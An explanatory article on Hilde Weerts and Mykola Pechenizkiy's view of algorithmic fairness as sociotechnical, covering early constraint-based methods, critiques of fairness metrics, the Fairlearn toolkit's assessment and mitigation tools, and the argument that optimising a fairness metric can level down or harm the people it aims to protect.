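# Hilde Weerts and Mykola Pechenizkiy on algorithmic fairness as a sociotechnical problem

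## Fairness as a constraint on prediction, and the first doubts (2009 to 2019)

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when algorithms treat people unfairly and how to measure or prevent it. Employers use algorithms to screen job applicants, banks use them to grant credit, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Much of the field's early work treated unfairness as a property of a model's predictions that an engineer could express as a number and then reduce. Hilde Weerts and Mykola Pechenizkiy, two computer scientists in the Netherlands, hold that no such number is enough to determine whether an algorithm is fair, because the answer also depends on why groups differ, who suffers harm and what the decision is for.

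Pechenizkiy is a full professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he holds the chair in data mining and directs the Center for Safe AI. Weerts completed her doctorate there in May 2025, according to *Home Stretch* (2025) in the university's news outlet Cursor. She is now an assistant professor in the same department.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "hire" and "reject". Its developers train it on past cases, each consisting of attributes (such as education and years of experience) and a label, the recorded outcome. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, so if the labels record biased decisions, a model that fits them well reproduces the bias. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) gives the example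 of an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. The bureau records a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior posts, the companies systematically favoured white men, so a model trained on these records to predict success will favour them too.

Deleting the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not affect the decision) often does little to reduce the gap in predictions between groups, because other attributes carry much of the same information. Occupation, marital status and working hours all correlate with sex. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees (models that classify by a branching series of tests) with and without the protected attribute. On Census Income, a standard American dataset of 48,842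 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the tree predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.48 percentage points with the sex attribute and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data from 2001, used to predict who held a prestigious occupation, deletion cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points. The gap was still large, and a developer cannot tell from the procedure beforehand which of the two results to expect.

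### The basic metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares an algorithm's outcomes between groups or individuals. Write A for a person's group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable outcome. The bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) means "given", so the expression is the probability of selection for a member of group a. This is the group's selection rate. Demographic parity is the condition that selection rates are equal across groups:

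P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The true label plays no part in this condition. Two further rates bring it in. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives whom the model wrongly selects, and the false negative rate is the share of true positives whom it wrongly passes over:

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

false negative rate = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

Equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of Weerts's online course text, applies this and other fairness definitions to a model trained on an invented hiring dataset. The model selects about 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants, so it violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds, mainly because its false negative rates differ. It wrongly rejects 19% of suitable men, 26% of suitable women and 36%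 of suitable non-binary applicants. Weerts adds that the difference in selection rates is a reason to look further, but that without more context it does not show whether there is a problem.

The two conditions also pull against each other. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive, and let t be the share of those positives whom the model correctly selects. With f for the false positive rate,

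selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If equalized odds holds, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are the same for both groups, and the selection rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in base rates. The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the model can't tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Which condition seems fairer depends a good deal on whether one trusts the labels. If "suitable" means only "someone hired this person in the past", a model with no errors reproduces past hiring decisions.

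### Relabelling and reweighing

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy did not trust the labels, and they chose a fairness condition that does not depend on them. They looked for an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given binary attribute, which amounts to demographic parity between two groups. This was an early example of what researchers now call fairness-aware machine learning, in which they change data, training or outputs so that a model satisfies a fairness metric. Both of their solutions remove the dependence from the training data and then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. They expected a model trained on balanced data to make more balanced predictions. The model needs the protected attribute only during training.

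If a company hired six of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants, its hiring rates were 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders called "massaging", changes some of the recorded outcomes. A preliminary model scores every applicant by how likely a positive label is. The method then marks the highest-scoring rejected women as hired and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men as rejected, so the total number of hires stays the same. These are the borderline cases, where a change should reduce accuracy least. The number of pairs to change is the gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the size of the dataset, here 0.3 × 10 × 10 / 20 = 1.5, which the method rounds up to two. That leaves four hired men and five hired women, a small gap in the other direction, though the rounding hardly matters in a dataset of thousands.

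Reweighing leaves every label as it is and changes how much each record counts. The weight of a record is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would make up if the two were independent, divided by the share that it does make up:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Nine of the twenty applicants were hired, so P(hired) = 0.45, and half of the applicants are men. If hiring were independent of gender, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the data. They make up 0.30, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. The same calculation gives the other weights.

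| Combination | People | Observed share | Share under independence | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 6 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Rejected men | 4 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 1.375 | 5.5 |
| Hired women | 3 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Rejected women | 7 | 0.35 | 0.275 | about 0.79 | 5.5 |

Each group still has a total weight of ten, and the weighted hiring rate in each is 4.5 / 10 = 0.45. During training, a mistake about a hired woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man.

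Balanced training data does not guarantee balanced predictions on new people, so the methods need testing on untouched data. Kamiran and Calders did this in a 2011 article. They wrote it without Pechenizkiy, extending the joint paper and two others. On Census Income, relabelling gave some of the best combinations of high accuracy and a small gap. Reweighing did somewhat worse, but better than deleting sex and the attributes most correlated with it. A related method, which duplicates or drops borderline records instead of weighting them, cut a decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The gaps also shrank considerably on the Dutch census and on American crime data, with little loss of accuracy.

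Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the labels themselves contain a gap. Kamiran and Calders proved that for a model that matches every label, narrowing the gap while keeping the number of selections fixed lowers accuracy in direct proportion to the reduction in the gap. In the example of twenty applicants, the loss is 15%, or three labels. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, part of the loss comes from the model no longer reproducing them, and Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is then debatable. Their experiments show that one can close a statistical gap with little loss of accuracy, but not that the resulting decisions are better, because the datasets contain no record of what a fair decision would have been.

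Kamiran and Calders also worried about the constraint itself. If more men than women have had two or more car accidents, an insurer that refuses drivers with such a record will turn away more men. Under demographic parity this counts as discrimination, even though the accident record explains the difference. One response is conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Weerts's course text gives the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate overall because they applied more often to competitive programmes. Equalising the overall rates would have put men at a disadvantage within programmes. Conditional parity helps, but someone must still decide which respects are legitimate. If companies have kept women out of a profession, years of experience will explain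 a gap in hiring rates, but the difference in experience is itself a result of discrimination.

### What the formal definitions leave out

By 2017 the field had many more definitions of fairness, and Pechenizkiy returned to the subject to examine what they meant. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) paired each definition with the theory of distributive justice (an account of who should get what) that it most resembles, and collected the objections social scientists and philosophers had raised to that theory.

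Leaving out the protected attribute corresponds to "colour-blind" policy, under which researchers have documented continuing discrimination in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. Demographic parity corresponds to a collective form of egalitarianism, familiar from affirmative action in India and the United States. Gajane and Pechenizkiy consider it an advantage that demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, since past decisions in employment or credit are often suspect. They also note that a model can satisfy it while choosing the wrong people within each group, as long as the numbers match. They give less weight to the objection that it violates merit, because this assumes that selection was meritocratic to begin with. Another definition, individual fairness, requires similar predictions for similar people. The difficulty is in choosing how to measure similarity. If the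 measure depends on the protected attribute, even indirectly, the model can meet the definition and still discriminate.

Their most far-reaching criticism concerns equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that compares false negative rates. They pair it with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of the same name, and with the objection that this principle cannot account for stunted ambition or the effects of race and gender on a person's prospects. For example, if a woman whose school steered her away from physics applies for an engineering post, her true label is "unsuitable", so a model that rejects her makes no error and her rejection does not affect the false negative rate. Weerts's course text calls the metric only "very loosely inspired" by the philosophical idea, and an objection to Rawls's principle does not automatically apply to the metric. This one does, because the metric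 takes each person's qualifications as given, however that person came to have or lack them.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy found that existing definitions of fairness did not adjust for circumstances that people did not choose. They proposed two theories that could. Under Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, unequal benefits are fair only if they result from people's own choices, and society should offset unchosen disadvantages. Amartya Sen's capability approach adds that people differ in their ability to turn the same opportunities into things they can do or be, and that fairness requires compensating for this difference too. Neither theory had a mathematical form in machine learning, and Gajane and Pechenizkiy admitted that both would require a great deal of information about people's lives. Critics of Sen also point out that his theory does not identify which capabilities matter. Still, the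 2017 article ends with a call to formalise both theories as better definitions of fairness.

### The abstraction error

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, doubted that better definitions of fairness would be enough to make systems fair. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. This habit, called abstraction, allows the same algorithm to predict both loan defaults and reoffending. Selbst and colleagues argue that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of a tool inside them. They cite Kamiran and Calders (2009) as one of many papers that treat the model and its data as the whole system. They also criticise a 2015 paper that two of them co-wrote.

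They derive five "traps" from this error. The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The developers may guarantee that the score treats racial groups alike, but the outcome that matters is release or detention, which the judge decides. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of the defendants in each of two groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for one group but overrides a quarter of the recommended releases for the other, the release rates are 60% and 45%, so the court's decisions violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it. Selbst and colleagues cite studies in which judges followed such scores inconsistently, which makes this scenario plausible, but they do not estimate how often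 such failures occur or how large they are.

The formalism trap is the belief that mathematics can capture the full meaning of fairness. When definitions conflict, as demographic parity and equalized odds do, no theorem determines which to keep. The choice depends on what happens to people after each kind of error. An employer who screens résumés with software can correct a false positive at the interview, but a false negative ends the candidate's chances. In criminal justice, where a "positive" is a prediction of danger, a false positive may keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues also argue that people legitimately dispute what fairness requires and change their minds about it, so anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side in a political argument. This applies directly to Gajane and Pechenizkiy's proposal, because someone would still have to decide which of Sen's capabilities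 count before putting them in a formula.

The word "sociotechnical" comes from science and technology studies, where it describes systems made up of people and institutions as well as machines. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) make the central claim that a system's results depend on how its technical and social parts affect each other, so an analyst who studies either alone will miss some of the causes. On this view, fairness belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone. Selbst and colleagues accept the objection that nobody can model a whole court, and ask designers to include at least one social element in what they model, such as the judge's response to the score, and to state what they leave out. They also ask designers to consider first whether to build the tool at all.

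The metrics are still useful, because a developer who never compares selection rates will not notice the gap in the employment bureau's predictions. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) combines a software library that computes the metrics with a user guide that warns about the traps.

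## The Fairlearn project: what the software does and what it leaves to people (2018 to 2026)

Fairlearn began as a tool for applying the kind of constraint that Selbst and colleagues criticised. Microsoft researcher Miroslav Dudík started it in May 2018 as a Python package to accompany his co-written paper on training a classifier under a fairness constraint, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Dudík and his colleague Hanna Wallach then tried to bring the research into industry and found that practitioners rarely needed to reduce unfairness in a yes-or-no classifier. Many of their models instead ranked people or predicted an amount. More often, practitioners needed to find out whether a system harmed some groups more than others, and they wanted guidance for their own field. Assessment and worked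 examples therefore became central to the project.

In 2021 Fairlearn moved from Microsoft's control to independent governance. It now has nine maintainers, including Dudík and Weerts. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* page lists version 0.14.0, of 8 June 2026, as the latest release. Much of the work since the 2023 paper has kept the library compatible with other Python software, but the maintainers have also added ways to estimate uncertainty and to relax a constraint. In version 0.11.0 they replaced the Census Income data in the beginners' guide with hospital records, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, a copy of the project's release notes.

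### Starting from harms

In the 2023 paper, Weerts and colleagues argue that unfairness has too many societal and technical sources for anyone to fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. They aim instead to help people assess harms, compare the effects of different remedies and make trade-offs that suit the situation. Sometimes this means arguing against deploying the system at all. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, defines unfairness by its impact on people, whatever the cause or intention. For this reason, the maintainers avoid the words "bias" and "debiasing" when they describe what the software does.

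A fairness-related harm is a negative effect of an AI system on a group of people. An allocation harm can occur when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a university place. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, even if it allocates nothing. For example, speech recognition may make more mistakes with a regional dialect. The guide also describes stereotyping, as when a search engine completes a query with a stereotype, and erasure, as when a text generator cannot name any female scientists of the 1800s. Fairlearn is most useful for allocation and quality-of-service harms because these are the easiest to measure, so a developer who starts from the available metrics could overlook stereotyping and erasure.

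Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* tells users to identify the possible harms, then the groups at risk, and then to measure the harms and compare them across groups. The software helps with measuring and comparing. The relevant groups depend on the application. For speech recognition they may include non-native speakers, and in many settings they include people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women.

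### Measuring results by group

The main tool for assessment is MetricFrame. A user supplies the true labels, the model's predictions, each person's group and one or more metrics. MetricFrame calculates every metric separately for each group and reports the differences or ratios between groups. The guide demonstrates this with 18 invented cases in three groups.

| Group | People | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
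|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| c | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 18 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap between groups | | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Groups b and c have the same selection rate, so demographic parity holds between them. The model wrongly selects two of the three people in group c whose true label is negative, and none in group b. This difference is less serious than it looks because group b has only one such person. If the model had selected that person, the group's false positive rate would have been 1 instead of 0.

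For this reason the guide recommends reporting the size of each group. The release notes for Fairlearn's v0.10.0 also list bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a result depends on chance. It draws many random samples from the data, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the metrics each time. If a gap varies widely between samples, its true size is very uncertain. This uncertainty grows as users divide the data by several attributes at once, because the groups become smaller.

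Summarising the table in one number requires a further choice. Fairlearn's default measure of how far a model departs from equalized odds is the larger of the two gaps in error rates, which is 1.00 here. Since version 0.11.0, users can average the two gaps instead, which gives 0.60 for the same predictions.

### What the label stands for

Error rates are only as meaningful as the labels used to calculate them. Construct validity is the degree to which a variable measures what it is supposed to measure, and it was low in an American healthcare algorithm that recommended patients for a programme of extra care. As an example of an allocation harm, Weerts and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others, which found that the algorithm was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. The programme was for people with high medical needs, but the algorithm's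 target variable, the quantity it had learned to predict, was the cost of their care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for Black patients.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other $6,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient higher. If a developer uses cost as the true value in MetricFrame, the software will report no error for either patient. Someone has to supply a separate measure of health to show that the ranking doesn't reflect how ill the patients are.

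The user guide adopts seven checks from the researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. One of them, convergent validity, is whether a measurement agrees with other accepted measurements of the same thing. Here, a developer could compare predicted costs with the number of chronic illnesses. Other checks need more than data. Content validity depends partly on whether people agree on what the concept means, and consequential validity concerns what will happen to people if an institution uses the measurement. The guide applies the same reasoning to fairness, which nobody can observe directly. Demographic parity is one way to measure fairness, so users should also check whether this metric captures what matters in their case.

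The maintainers try to give each example in the guide a realistic setting and to describe harms to real people. Weerts teaches in a similar way. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial in her online course text, uses Fairlearn to examine COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Students learn to run the analysis and to consider whether the estimates are reliable and the measurements valid.

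### Changing the model

Fairlearn can also alter a model's predictions. CorrelationRemover does this by changing the data before training. It uses linear regression to estimate the part of each attribute that varies with group membership, subtracts that part and then drops the group column. If equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and the men average ten years of experience and the women six, it subtracts two years from each man's experience and adds two to each woman's, so that both groups average eight. A setting called alpha controls the strength of the adjustment. At 0.5, the averages would move only halfway, to nine and seven.

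CorrelationRemover removes only linear relationships, according to Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide. If every woman had ten years of experience, half the men had five and the other half had fifteen, men and women would both average ten years and the method would change nothing. A decision tree could still identify every woman from her experience. The maintainers therefore recommend the method mainly for linear models.

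ExponentiatedGradient, which implements the method in the 2018 paper, acts during training. Agarwal and colleagues showed how to turn one problem with a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. The algorithm looks for a model that keeps this total low:

error + sum over constraints of λ × (violation − permitted violation)

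Each λ is a penalty for breaking one constraint. The algorithm trains a model, checks which constraints it breaks, raises the penalties on those, converts the penalties into new labels and weights for the training data, and trains again. In an example from Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, a model selects 60% of group a, 20% of group b and 40% of people overall, so each group is 0.2 away from the overall rate. If the user allows a deviation of only 0.01, the new labels and weights push the model to select fewer people from group a and more from group b. The two groups may still end up 0.02 apart, since the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate.

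The reweighing method in the previous section calculates its weights once, from the data. ExponentiatedGradient keeps adjusting them in response to the model's predictions, which gives it more control over those predictions. It produces a mixture of models from different rounds, and the software picks one at random for each prediction. The same applicant could therefore receive a different answer on a second attempt.

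ThresholdOptimizer does not change the trained model. It sets a separate cut-off on the model's scores for each group. With few people, fixed rules often cannot make the groups' rates match exactly. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of Weerts's course text, gives an example with ten people, in which a model selects six of six citizens and one of four non-citizens. A method that reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the non-citizens changes this to four of six and three of four, so non-citizens now have the higher selection rate. ThresholdOptimizer can reach the rates in between by choosing randomly between two cut-offs. If a strict cut-off finds 60% of a group's true positives and a looser one finds 70%, using the looser one for 30% of decisions gives an expected rate of 63%.

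Fairlearn's guide to the method applies it to hospital records to predict which patients will soon return, aiming to find the same share of returning patients among women as among men. For women, the two cut-offs are 0.096 and 0.110, and a score between them gets a positive prediction with a probability of about 0.37. For men, the cut-offs are 0.099 and 0.104, and the probability is about 0.002. A woman with a score of 0.10 therefore has about a 37% chance of a positive prediction, while a man with the same score has almost none.

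The maintainers warn that some applications cannot accept such randomness. The method also needs to know each person's group when the decision is made, which may legally count as direct discrimination, and it can close a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. It originally had to satisfy the chosen condition exactly, which often reduced accuracy considerably. Fairlearn's release notes for *v0.13.0* describe an option that lets some gap remain, except under equalized odds.

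### The wish to automate

Developers who can impose a fairness constraint with a few lines of code may also want software to choose the whole model. Automated machine learning (AutoML) tries many combinations of algorithms and settings and keeps those that score best on a given metric. Some researchers have added fairness metrics to the search. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023), by Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues including Pechenizkiy, concludes that fairness cannot be automated, although these systems can help with part of the work.

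One reason is that the search starts after people have made some of the most important decisions. A city can use machine learning to look for fraud in welfare applications, or to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The choice between these projects affects who benefits and who suffers, but someone who only compares fraud models will not see that the other project was possible. The search also leaves out changes outside the model. A court worried about false positives in predictions of reoffending could reduce their number, but it could also make each one less harmful by sending defendants to a community service programme instead of jail.

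Unequal base rates may result from past injustice or from faulty labels, such as arrest records that reflect biased policing. Weerts and colleagues point out that no one can tell from the data alone which explanation is right. An AutoML system can flag the difference in base rates, but someone who knows how the institution collected the data must find out what caused it.

Based on this division of labour, they propose that the software flag unequal base rates and very small groups, request documentation about the data, and deliberately slow users down so that they think before accepting its suggestion. They also propose that it account for uncertainty, because the largest gap among several small groups tends to exaggerate the true disparity.

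They also see advantages in showing users a range of models instead of only the best one that satisfies a constraint. Suppose three models have error rates of 10%, 11% and 15%, with gaps in selection rates of 12, 5 and 1 percentage points. A search that permits a gap of at most 4 points returns only the third model, so users don't learn that allowing a gap of 5 points would have cut the error rate from 15% to 11%. If they see all three models, they can discuss whether the limit makes sense, though they still have to decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

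Weerts and colleagues are harsher about how researchers test these methods. They write that they "cannot endorse" using the existing benchmark tasks to claim progress in fairness research. Researchers often choose the datasets because they are available, and a better score on them has little connection to any real decision. This criticism also applies to earlier experiments such as those of Kamiran and Calders, who measured gaps in census data that no employer or bank was using.

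There is still a good case for automating the technical work. In research that the paper cites, ordinary algorithms with well-chosen settings matched or outperformed some algorithms designed for fairness. Automation can also prevent errors in testing and save time, which practitioners could spend on the data and on talking to the people affected. But the paper presents this as a hope, and it also describes pressures against it. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much, organisations may favour rapid deployment, and employees can find it hard to get resources for fairness work. A company might therefore use the time saved to release its model sooner.

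One could similarly object that Fairlearn makes mitigation so easy that it invites the use its own guide warns against. The *fairlearn fairness* entry in the registry of Tessl, a software company, presents the library as a series of short steps, which include applying ThresholdOptimizer with demographic parity as the constraint and then automatically checking whether selection rates differ by more than 0.10. The check uses no information about harms or about why the groups differ. A system that chose applicants by lottery would usually pass it, given enough applicants.

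The maintainers respond to this objection mostly through documentation, which helps only those who read it. Fairlearn has no tool that selects a mitigation algorithm for the user, and the maintainers say that better data collection or monitoring after deployment may do more for fairness. Weerts and colleagues cite Holstein and colleagues (2019) and Deng and colleagues (2022) as evidence that practitioners often do not know how to fit fairness toolkits into their work. They also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that practitioners may take the output of tools for explaining models at face value. These findings make the objection plausible, but they do not establish how often people use Fairlearn to impose a constraint without first assessing the harms. Removing the algorithms from the library might not help, because reweighing, for example, needs only one short formula, and developers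 could easily write it themselves without seeing the warnings.

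## The moral case against optimising a fairness metric (2022 to 2025)

Weerts's doctoral thesis, *Decoding Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), draws on philosophy, law and social science to work out which technical methods make sense, and when. She told Cursor her main conclusion was that developers must judge each case separately and find the root cause of an inequality before they try to correct it. She gave the example of an Amazon model that learned from the company's past hiring and selected men's résumés more often than women's. Perhaps more men had applied, or recruiters were biased, or more men had the right qualifications. A developer who equalises the selection rates without finding the cause makes the same correction in all three cases.

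Weerts and Pechenizkiy developed the philosophical side of this argument with the ethicist Lambèr Royakkers in *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022). Philosophers had already debated which fairness metrics are justified, and the three considered whether it is also justified to have an algorithm enforce them. By July 2024 they had renamed the paper *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, and the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* published it in 2025.

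### From measure to target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school that must raise its average exam mark can teach its pupils better, but it can also keep the weakest ones out of the exam. Fairness-aware machine learning turns a fairness metric into a target, so it relies on fairness metrics being an exception to the law. Weerts and colleagues argue that they are particularly vulnerable to it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

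1. Equal rates are fair only under certain assumptions about why groups differ and how a decision affects people.
2. The formula for a metric contains none of these assumptions. It only compares rates.
3. An algorithm that maximises accuracy under the constraint may therefore return any solution with the right rates, including one that does nothing for the people its designers wanted to protect.
4. The way the rates become equal matters morally, because it determines who gains, who loses and whether similar people receive similar decisions.

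A model can therefore satisfy a metric without producing the fair distribution the metric was chosen to achieve. The 2022 version concludes that the same algorithm, with the same metric, may be justified in one social context and not in another. The 2024 revision centres on Goodhart's law and concludes that enforcing a metric can harm the people it was supposed to help.

### When equal rates are fair

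To identify the assumptions behind a metric, Weerts and colleagues extend a framework by Corinna Hertweck and others, which traces inequality from people's innate potential to a model's predictions. They add a final step, the benefit or harm that a prediction brings to the person it is about.

| Step | Possible distortion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From potential to actual abilities | Life's bias | A talented student has no access to a good school |
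| From abilities to recorded data | Measurement bias | Managers give women lower appraisal scores than equally knowledgeable men |
| From data to predictions | Technical bias | A model is less accurate for one group |
| From predictions to their effects | Unequal utility | An interview is worth more to someone who is unemployed |

The final step matters because a positive prediction does not benefit everyone. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in group A have a disease, compared with 10 of every 100 in group B, because many people in A live where nutritious food is hard to find. A perfect test would select 20 people from A and 10 from B for preventive treatment, which has severe side effects. If the test must satisfy demographic parity by selecting 15 from each group, five sick people in A go untreated and five healthy people in B suffer the side effects without any benefit. The numbers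 are invented, but the case comes from the paper. Someone who looked only at the cause of the difference might favour demographic parity because the cause is unjust, but this would withhold treatment from sick people in the group that had suffered the injustice.

On this account, demographic parity is defensible if the groups have equal potential, unjust circumstances explain the gap, and selection benefits those selected. It is also defensible if the groups are equally qualified and only the measurements differ. Equalized odds is a better candidate if the labels are trustworthy but the model predicts less accurately for one group.

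### How an algorithm makes the rates equal

The paper's test case is the method behind Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, with its separate and sometimes randomised cut-offs, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Any cut-off implies a view about how bad different mistakes are. If a model's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 really are positives, the best cut-off is

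t = (c(FP) − c(TN)) / (c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP))

Here c measures how bad a false positive, true negative, false negative or true positive is. If c is 0 for correct decisions and both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. An employer who uses 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women therefore acts as if rejecting a suitable woman were four times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, while the two mistakes were equally bad for men. One could defend that view, for instance because women have had fewer chances elsewhere. But the algorithm picks the cut-offs that equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy, whether or not anyone holds that view.

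Optimising a fairness metric can also make people worse off without helping anyone. If a model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, wrongly rejecting another 20 in A would equalise the error rates without helping anyone in B.

| | Rejected in A | Rejected in B | Gap in false negative rates | Total wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 30 | 20 points | 40 |
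| Find 20 more qualified people in B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Reject 20 more qualified people in A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Both changes close the gap completely. Rejecting more people in A does so by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

An algorithm that also maximises accuracy would return the solution with fewer mistakes if it could, but the data may not allow it. Suppose that the model wrongly selects 20% of the unqualified people in each group, and at that level finds 90% of the qualified people in A but only 70% in B. Suppose also that it is less accurate for B at every other cut-off. A lower cut-off for B would find more qualified people but also let in more unqualified ones, so B can never match A on both error rates. The only way to reach equalized odds is to make the decisions about A worse. A developer could do this by ignoring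 the scores of two in every seven people in A, chosen at random, and selecting a fifth of those people by lottery. The false positive rate stays at 20%, and the share of qualified people whom the model finds falls to

5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20% = 70%

Weerts had this kind of method in mind when she told Cursor about an algorithm that in effect flipped a coin for certain decisions. Its outcomes were equal mainly because it worked equally poorly for every group.

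Randomness treats identical applicants differently, and it also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a decision, because there is no reason for the decision. Hardt and colleagues' method randomises decisions only for applicants who score between two cut-offs, where the scores are supposed to be uncertain. Weerts and colleagues reply that a poorly calibrated score does not reliably identify borderline cases. The method also does not limit the distance between the cut-offs, so in the extreme everyone in a group could receive a random decision.

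Lowering accuracy for the better-off group can sometimes help the other group. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, rejecting a qualified person in A frees a place that may go to someone in B. Weerts and colleagues think one could defend this exchange if B has suffered historical injustice. A missed diagnosis in A, by contrast, does not help any patient in B.

### One gap, several causes

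Weerts (2026) sets out the practical side of the root-cause argument in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* ("Algorithms and Discrimination"), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. A model may have a higher false negative rate for one group because it predicts poorly for that group, but the rates can also differ when it predicts equally well for both. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.6 or 0.2, the scores are calibrated in each group, and the cut-off is 0.5.

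| Group | Score 0.6 | Score 0.2 | Qualified people | Qualified but rejected | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 28 | 16 | 57% |

A score means the same thing in both groups, but the false negative rate is more than twice as high in group B because the base rates differ. That difference could come from invalid labels or from real inequality in society, and an algorithm that minimises the gap in error rates treats both cases the same way.

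If a model predicts poorly for one group, the obvious remedy is to get better information about that group, by collecting more cases or looking for variables that better predict its outcomes. Developers can also compare several models, since models with similar overall accuracy may differ in how well they serve a particular group. A fairness constraint during training helps little because it adds no information.

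Invalid labels require better labels or a different target variable. In the healthcare example from the previous section, Weerts suggests replacing the cost of care with validated biological measures of health. In fraud detection, an agency often has labels only for people it chose to inspect, so it may need to inspect a random sample. Reweighing can sometimes correct a skewed selection if the data still cover everyone sufficiently, but it can't identify which labels are wrong. Even if an employer suspects that past recruiters were biased, the data do not show which rejected applicants deserved the job, so equalising the error rates will select the right people only by luck.

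Real inequality has no standard technical remedy. Sometimes an institution can address the cause. For example, if a group of citizens is selected for checks more often because many of them do not know about a payment obligation, better information could reduce the difference. In other cases, someone has to make a value judgement about how far the institution should compensate for a disadvantage it did not create.

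Toon Calders, who co-wrote the 2009 paper on independence constraints with Pechenizkiy, has come to a similar position. In a keynote lecture, Calders (2024) said that the preferred action depends on the type of bias and that some fairness interventions make things worse. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025) tests how much the type of bias matters. It takes real datasets with little discrimination, treats them as fair, and adds bias to either the labels or the selection of people. The original data then serves as a standard for comparison, which the early census experiments lacked.

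### Raising the worse-off group

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, treat levelling down as a fault of the whole field. They showed it in experiments with Fairlearn and a second toolkit, and cite earlier research that found it in computer vision. They blame the habit of defining fairness only as a gap between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Such a definition covers only equality and takes no account of how well or badly off people are, or whether the worst-off should come first.

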